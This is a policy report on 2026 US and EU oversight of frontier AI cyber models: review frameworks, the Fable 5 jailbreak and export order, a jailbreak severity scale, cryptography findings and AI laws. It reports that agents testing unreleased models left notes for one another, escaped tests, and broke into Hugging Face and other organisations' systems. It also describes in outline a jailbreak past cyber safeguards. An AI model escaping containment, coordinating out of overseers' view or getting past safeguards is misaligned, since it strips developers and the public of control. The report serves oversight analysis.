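The reported definition excludes open models, which the order does not. It may also cover more than cyber capabilities, the only ones the order's threshold concerns. A month later, one source told Axios that the definition still amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

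Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to users, but it happens too late to catch dangers during development. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another, according to Nolan. A review in the last month before release could have missed that behaviour. The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would reduce the internal risk, but only for those 30 days. The framework has no process for companies to report incidents with unreleased models to the public.

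The government does not appear to have published a list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, which is weaker than a signed commitment. Only a few reviews are publicly known:

- The government worked closely with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.
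- Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed a review of Astra in early September and called it a "productive process", Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported.

The first two came before the framework was ready, so Astra is the most likely of the three to have gone through it. The government does not appear to have published its findings on any of them.

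It is also unclear how trusted partners are jointly chosen. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, which resembles the process the order describes, but neither side appears to have confirmed that this review happens under the framework. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner.

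### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The White House announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Steptoe explains that anyone may report a flaw, anonymously if they prefer. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes how the reports pass through VINCE, the coordination software that Akrites is also building on.

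The White House (2026) wrote in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but it gave no numbers. Arghire reported that officials also did not disclose which companies were taking part, which AI models they used or how they ranked flaws. By early December, the government did not appear to have published a count of reports received or flaws fixed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the clearinghouse works, and they have less to check than they do with Anthropic's ledger, which is itself unreliable.

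Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This role is sensible because the Treasury and CISA can learn which software banks and utilities depend on, while an open-source maintainer often doesn't know who uses the code.

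Gold Eagle is less likely to shorten the backlog of repairs. The White House built it from existing resources, and the order's only grant provision directs officials to look for funding for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, not for repairs.

Companies also have to trust the government enough to report flaws. The NSA helps defend US systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so a company might worry that the agency would prefer to keep a useful flaw unpatched. Another reason for caution is that the future of the 2015 information-sharing law is uncertain, a concern K&L Gates (2026) raised soon after the launch.

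### Could a leading developer refuse?

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a system of soft compliance (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). She thinks a developer has no real room to refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk.

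Events in June support Ji. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that two weeks after export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations at the government's request. OpenAI described this as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The ban on mandatory licensing offered little protection because it limits only what section 3 of the order authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

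Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers can find dangers that a developer missed, and a completed review may reassure customers. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. Altman stressed that the Astra review was voluntary but said "we of course did it."

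No leading US developer appears to have openly refused a review, so nobody knows what would happen if one did. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Thierer's. Most developers can safely ignore the framework, and many will never be invited. The few companies with the most capable closed models can legally refuse, but doing so is risky because the government has already shown it can take a model off the market by other means.

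This gives officials some of the power of a licensing authority without the usual limits. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that, before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked how the government would classify models as security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

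Bank supervision could also make Gold Eagle less voluntary for banks. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects that supervisors might refer to it in future guidance on managing vulnerabilities. A bank that stayed out might then have to explain why to its supervisor, even though no law required it to join.

The administration has since asked companies for more commitments. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and independent audits. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* implies that the agreement is not legally binding. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the White House announced on 4 December that AI companies had committed to set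 minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor. An auditor could check claims that the public cannot, but the value of the audit will depend largely on whether the companies write the standards, choose the auditor and decide what to publish.

### Secret thresholds and smaller developers

A company that did not attend the August meeting may not know whether its next model is covered or what it would be agreeing to by submitting it. Semafor foresaw this problem on the day of the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. The largest companies could comment on the draft and plan their releases around it.

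Developers of open models disagree about whether their exclusion helps or harms them. They avoid a possible 30-day delay, which is useful to a company trying to catch up. But some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That concern is reasonable if banks or federal agencies begin to ask suppliers for proof of a review, though there is little sign so far that they have. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open models that most worry US officials.

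Groups with very different views of regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind a decision. By 3 September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

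The government has given only a partial explanation. The order classifies the benchmark, which makes sense because a published test could show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the order does not classify the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" information just because it was unclassified.

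That reply doesn't justify withholding the rest of the document. The government could keep the test questions and the threshold secret while publishing who conducts a review, how long it may take, how officials choose trusted partners and how a developer can challenge a decision. Publishing these details would not help an attacker, and it would give a small company the same information as OpenAI when it decides whether to take part.

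## Two cases of government intervention in 2026

In June 2026, the US government issued a legally binding order for Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic cut off all users' access to them the same day. Later that year, according to press reports, the government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause research on cryptography, though the request apparently had no legal force. In both cases, officials acted on dangers that outsiders could not examine.

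### Fable 5 is released and withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had earlier judged models of this class too dangerous to release (Goldman, 2026), but was now confident in its new safeguards. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had worked with Anthropic's staff for thousands of hours to try to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

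Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and an investor in Anthropic, so the warning came from inside the collaboration. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that officials heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

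The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to The Edge Singapore. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, three days after Fable 5 became available.

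On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

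The government made only a brief public case, attributing the report to a "highly credible trusted partner" without publishing it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the concern as one of national security, because anyone who jailbreaks a frontier model may be able to make it produce attack tools. Officials had particular reason to worry about Fable 5, because only its safeguards distinguish it from Mythos 5.

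Anthropic replied that the safeguards had barely failed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak, so an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that was not already available elsewhere.

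This is a good argument if the tests were sound, but Anthropic ran them itself, and no independent tester appears to have published a check. The argument also accounts for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report better than for the rest of the report. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters write that, by Anthropic's later account, the technique also led the model to generate demonstration code in one case. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, published after the episode, finding a flaw that other models can find is low-risk, but developing an exploit falls in a higher-risk category that the safeguards should block. Generating the demonstration code was a real failure of the safeguards, though a small one if GPT-5.5 could write the same code.

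Other evidence suggests that officials were right to distrust the safeguards in general but had little reason to single out Anthropic. CNAS reports that the UK institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the government issued no comparable order against OpenAI. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no developer could release a new one.

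The order was also poorly matched to the danger. As written, it would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak. It covered Mythos 5 too, even though that model's vetted users were already allowed to do most of what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might unlock. Officials may have been worried more broadly about foreign access to such models, but they did not say so publicly.

### What defenders lost

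Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks. Anthropic had extended Glasswing well beyond the United States ten days before the order, and the 26 June exception did not help members abroad. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that parts of the NSA also lost access. One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

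The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* stresses the effect on independent and open-source developers, many of them foreign, who use AI coding tools to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The group has run public exercises in breaking AI models at the DEF CON hacking conference.

The loss was partial, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. Glasswing members could presumably also return to Mythos Preview. Nobody appears to have counted the scans or repairs that the suspension delayed, so AI Village's claim that the order did more harm than good is a judgement, though a plausible one, since the jailbreak seems to have offered attackers little.

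Companies also had to find out where they were using the models. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that an internal tool might send requests to a controlled model without its users knowing. If one of those users was a foreign national, their use of the model could count as an export even inside a US office. The firm advised clients to identify which employees, contractors and automated systems could reach such models.

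### The argument about process

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted that power to come from a statute and to follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order met none of those conditions.

AI Village took a similar position. It helped draft, and signed, a 14 June open letter asking the government to reconsider and return to a more transparent process. The group accepts that states may regulate their companies and that determined attackers can defeat safeguards. But it believes all large language models share that weakness, so a rule requiring perfect resistance could not be applied consistently. It wants officials to consult security specialists before taking away a defensive tool.

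CNAS argued that the government had no reliable way to find out how serious the jailbreak was, and took no position on its severity. It proposed that the NSA and CAISI set up a standing process in which officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, grade it and choose a proportionate response. Responses would range from a patch to stronger measures, such as checking users' identities or, at the extreme, cutting off public access.

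Under the second step of that process, officials would have run Amazon's test on GPT-5.5 before writing to Anthropic. They would then have known whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new, which was the disputed point. The test need not have taken long, and a temporary block on the technique could have limited the danger in the meantime. The government does not appear to have announced such a process since.

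### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drafted its own answer with its Glasswing partners, a group that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published when Fable 5 returned, has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

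- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
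- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy or widespread the jailbreak is.

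Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and made it find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would presumably score 4. Breadth would score 0 if the jailbreak worked on nothing else, and discoverability would score 0 if the person who found the jailbreak told only the model's developer. Ease of weaponisation would depend on how much of the attack the model wrote. The total might look modest, but reviewers could raise the level because the jailbreak had exposed a critical flaw in software used almost everywhere.

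Today, the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model output would give an attacker no capability gain.

Measuring against existing tools makes sense, since withdrawing one model protects nobody if attackers can switch to another. But it also lets a careless developer lower everyone's scores. Once one company releases a model that freely finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that gets a rival's model to do the same receives a lower score, even if the public is in more danger than before.

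The shortcut would also have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If GPT-5.5 could produce everything in Amazon's demonstration, the jailbreak was CJS-0 and needed no recall. CNAS's proposed scale has no such cut-off. Already available capabilities lower the grade on one of its four criteria, and whether a jailbreak keeps working through long autonomous tasks is considered separately. Anthropic has called its own scale an early draft and invited criticism, but it has not specified who would assign the scores when a developer and the government disagree, which was the problem in June.

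### Anthropic's commitments and whether it kept them

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described some of them in a letter that Reuters saw. According to Thomas and colleagues, Anthropic had agreed to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity. Anthropic also relaunched Fable 5 with new safety classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks.

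The classifiers are the easiest of these to check, because users can see what the model refuses. Anthropic's later public models still blocked most security work in October, so the company does not seem to have quietly relaxed its safeguards after the controls ended. As a result, defenders without special access faced more refusals.

There is some evidence of joint work on protocols. Anthropic commented on the government's draft framework for testing frontier models, and since October it has reviewed applications for its least restricted tier with US officials. Neither side appears to have said that these steps fulfil the June agreement. The government has not published any reports it received of malicious activity, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic sent all that it should have.

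Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The department does not appear to have reinstated it, which is weak evidence that Anthropic has complied but suggests that officials have been satisfied enough to leave its models on the market. The threat also makes these promises firmer than most voluntary ones, because the department can decide whether Anthropic has kept them.

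### Weaknesses in the mathematics

The second case began with research that AI companies had been doing partly in public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

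Other discoveries stayed secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times then reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI weeks earlier to pause this research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says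 it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The reports of the request rely on accounts from unnamed people.

The public warning is better documented. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not name the systems at risk. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move.

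The agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if an attack is possible in principle but needs more computing power than almost anyone has. An enemy could also record encrypted messages now and read them once the attack becomes practical.

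Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause or mention the reported request.

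The usual practices for disclosing a flaw do not fit this case well. No single maintainer can patch a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected method must replace it. The replacement already exists, so the companies could tell people what to do without naming the weak algorithm. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer, and without more detail they cannot tell which systems to change first.

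### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, argued for secrecy about dangerous findings but against slowing the search for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic researchers, and accepts that the people who run affected systems may need time before a discovery becomes public. Its case for continuing the search is that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

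The events support the second point. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too. Open models trail by six or seven months in hacking. If they trail by the same amount in this kind of mathematics, which is far from certain, rivals could reach the summer's discoveries by early 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI might still be replacing their own encryption. A pause in American research would not delay those rivals unless they were relying on stolen results.

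The risk of theft is the best reason for the NSA's reported request. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Each improvement to an attack makes it more valuable to steal, and a small team has fewer people who could leak it. This risk supports limiting work that turns known weaknesses into practical attacks, but it is a poor reason to stop testing the cryptographic methods that the world is being told to adopt.

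A broader pause could stop useful research such as Anthropic's work on lattices, a mathematical structure used in much post-quantum encryption. On 30 November the company published a new quantum attack on some lattice schemes. Goldwasser explains that the attack would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten systems in use today, and that schemes built on less structured lattices are unaffected. Designers can use such results to choose safer methods before everyone has switched to post-quantum encryption. If researchers had stopped looking for attacks, a flaw in the new standards might have surfaced only after the whole internet depended on them.

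As with Gold Eagle, the NSA's double role raises the worry that the agency might keep a weakness for its own use. The December warning counts against this, because every organisation that follows the NSA's advice is no longer vulnerable to the attack.

### An order and a request

The two interventions gave the companies very different things to respond to.

| | June export order | Reported cryptography request |
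|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control law, through a private letter to one company | No legal order is known |
| Notice | Took effect on the day it arrived | Private talks since the summer; the public learned of the request weeks after it was made |
| Published reasons | A general reference to national security and a trusted partner's report | A general warning about cryptography, but no explanation of the request |
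| Route of appeal | Limited, mainly within the Commerce Department | None, though a company could refuse |

Greenberg Traurig calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide, identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department uses these notices to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first publishing a rule that applies to everyone. The company may apply for the licence or appeal to a senior official in the same department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

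Anthropic negotiated instead, and regained full access in less than three weeks. It had hundreds of millions of users, a model that the NSA wanted, and press attention. A small developer with the same legal rights would have had much less to bargain with, and might have run out of money while it waited.

A request is gentler than an order, and it let the companies keep working with officials on what to tell the public. But it gives courts no order to review, and Congress and the press cannot easily question a request they have not heard of. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

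## What the law requires of AI developers and software makers

By December 2026, laws about AI covered several jobs that the collaborations do voluntarily, though neither the June export order nor the NSA's reported request was based on such a law. Three US states have passed one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties start a year later. It passed with five opposing votes across both chambers, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and the Cyber Resilience Act regulates software and connected devices.

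The table lists the main duties. A "large developer" is one that trains frontier models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Function | What the law requires | Of whom | From | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | California: assess catastrophic risks under the company's own published framework and publish a summary | Large developers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
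| | New York: the same | Large developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| | EU: test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce its risks | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Control of access | EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a model if the Commission requires it | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | As above |
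| Reporting AI incidents | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | All frontier developers | January 2026 | $1 million, for large developers only |
| | New York: within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
| | EU: report serious incidents without undue delay | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
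| Disclosing and fixing flaws | EU: report flaws that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours | Manufacturers of software and devices | 11 September 2026 | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| | EU: fix flaws and supply security updates | The same manufacturers | 11 December 2027 | As above |
| Outside audit | Illinois: an independent audit every year | Large developers | 1 January 2028 | Civil penalty |

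### States enforce rules that the companies write

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will recognise and respond to dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. Neither law prescribes a particular test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable ones. The state can fine a company that skips a test it promised, but a company that promises less has fewer commitments for the state to enforce. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

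The fines are small relative to revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, and the share is smaller for bigger companies. The EU's fine is 3% of revenue, so it rises as a company grows.

New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement. Those that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Act does not let officials refuse a statement because they consider a model unsafe, so registration is not a licence. Developers also pay proportional shares of the running costs of the office that supervises them.

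Illinois requires annual outside audits, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies must publish redacted audit reports and send copies to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They will examine a developer's own safety practices, so an auditor would probably have no reason to count the flaws Glasswing's members have fixed.

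Incident reporting is much narrower than the table suggests. California and New York define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or theft of them, leading to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
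- loss of control of a model, leading to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face probably met none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and no reported loss came near $1 billion. The fourth condition might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Reports that companies file are exempt from public-records law, but California will produce anonymised annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028.

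### When a restricted model counts as released

Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April and withheld it from everyone else. Under California and New York law, that would normally count as deploying the model, which both states define as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Neither law sets a minimum number of users or mentions payment, so sharing a model with one partner is enough to meet the definition.

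Both make an exception for access whose primary purpose is "developing or evaluating the frontier model". The exception covers tests by CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute. It probably does not cover Glasswing, whose members used the model to evaluate their own software. Anthropic also wanted to learn from their experience, but it would have difficulty arguing that this was the primary purpose because it planned to charge them by the token.

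New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A similar programme in 2027 would easily meet that condition, since the launch partners include JPMorganChase, a New York bank.

By the time it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a report giving the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and summaries of the developer's risk assessments. The developer does not have to name the organisations that got access or explain why it chose them.

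The definition of a frontier model may leave a larger gap, because both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less. If Mythos Preview is one of them, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report on it, regardless of its hacking ability. The laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning, which may put some models above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

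The AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and so carries the strictest duties. Those duties apply only once a provider places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply counts, and here too the definition has no minimum number of customers.

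In April, Anthropic had a good defence based on where its model was available. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that access was still limited to mainly US companies and government agencies in May. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, considered whether the Act might still apply through a clause on AI output used in the EU. CMS found it unclear whether this clause would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack software there. The clause is a weak basis for applying the duties in question, because it refers to AI systems and the duties apply to models. CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

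Both defences have weakened since Glasswing expanded abroad and Anthropic opened applications. If a manufacturer in Germany uses Mythos to scan its products, Anthropic is supplying a working tool and can hardly call the arrangement research into the model. ENISA's reported access is a weaker example, because a public agency examining a model may not be a commercial customer.

The state laws are clearer about models that nobody outside the company can use. The duties they impose depend on who trained the model, and large developers must send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. In Europe, the AI Act's first big dispute is over how to treat unreleased models.

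### The EU inquiries into escaped agents

The dispute concerns the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that got into three other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information on the models' security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their use.

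Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

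The comparison gives a reason for a regulator to want this power, but does not show that the Act grants it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run to gather data. An accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

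The Commission has a better argument if the companies later released the models in question. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that reading, a company that sells a model in the EU is also responsible for how it contained that model during testing. In Stanciuc's account, people familiar with the matter similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would not cover a model that its developer never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on such cases because the Act is product legislation built around the market.

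Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report required by the Act. The Act required the report after OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service from which programmers download components.

If the Commission proceeds, it will have powers that CAISI lacks. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand a model's source code and weights and require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators did. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

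The European Commission's AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers often. Forty of its 140 staff members work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, but does not expect the expansion to be ready until 2027.

In the United States, the same companies face action under older, more general laws. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

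### What software makers owe

The AI laws regulate the models that find flaws, but the Cyber Resilience Act has more to do with repairing those flaws. For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go to a national response team and to ENISA.

The duty would have applied to very few of Anthropic's findings, since VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of them. Until December 2027, if nobody exploits a flaw that Mythos found, the manufacturer can leave it unfixed for months without breaking the Act. The Act also sets no deadline for an outside finder such as Anthropic to tell the manufacturer about a flaw.

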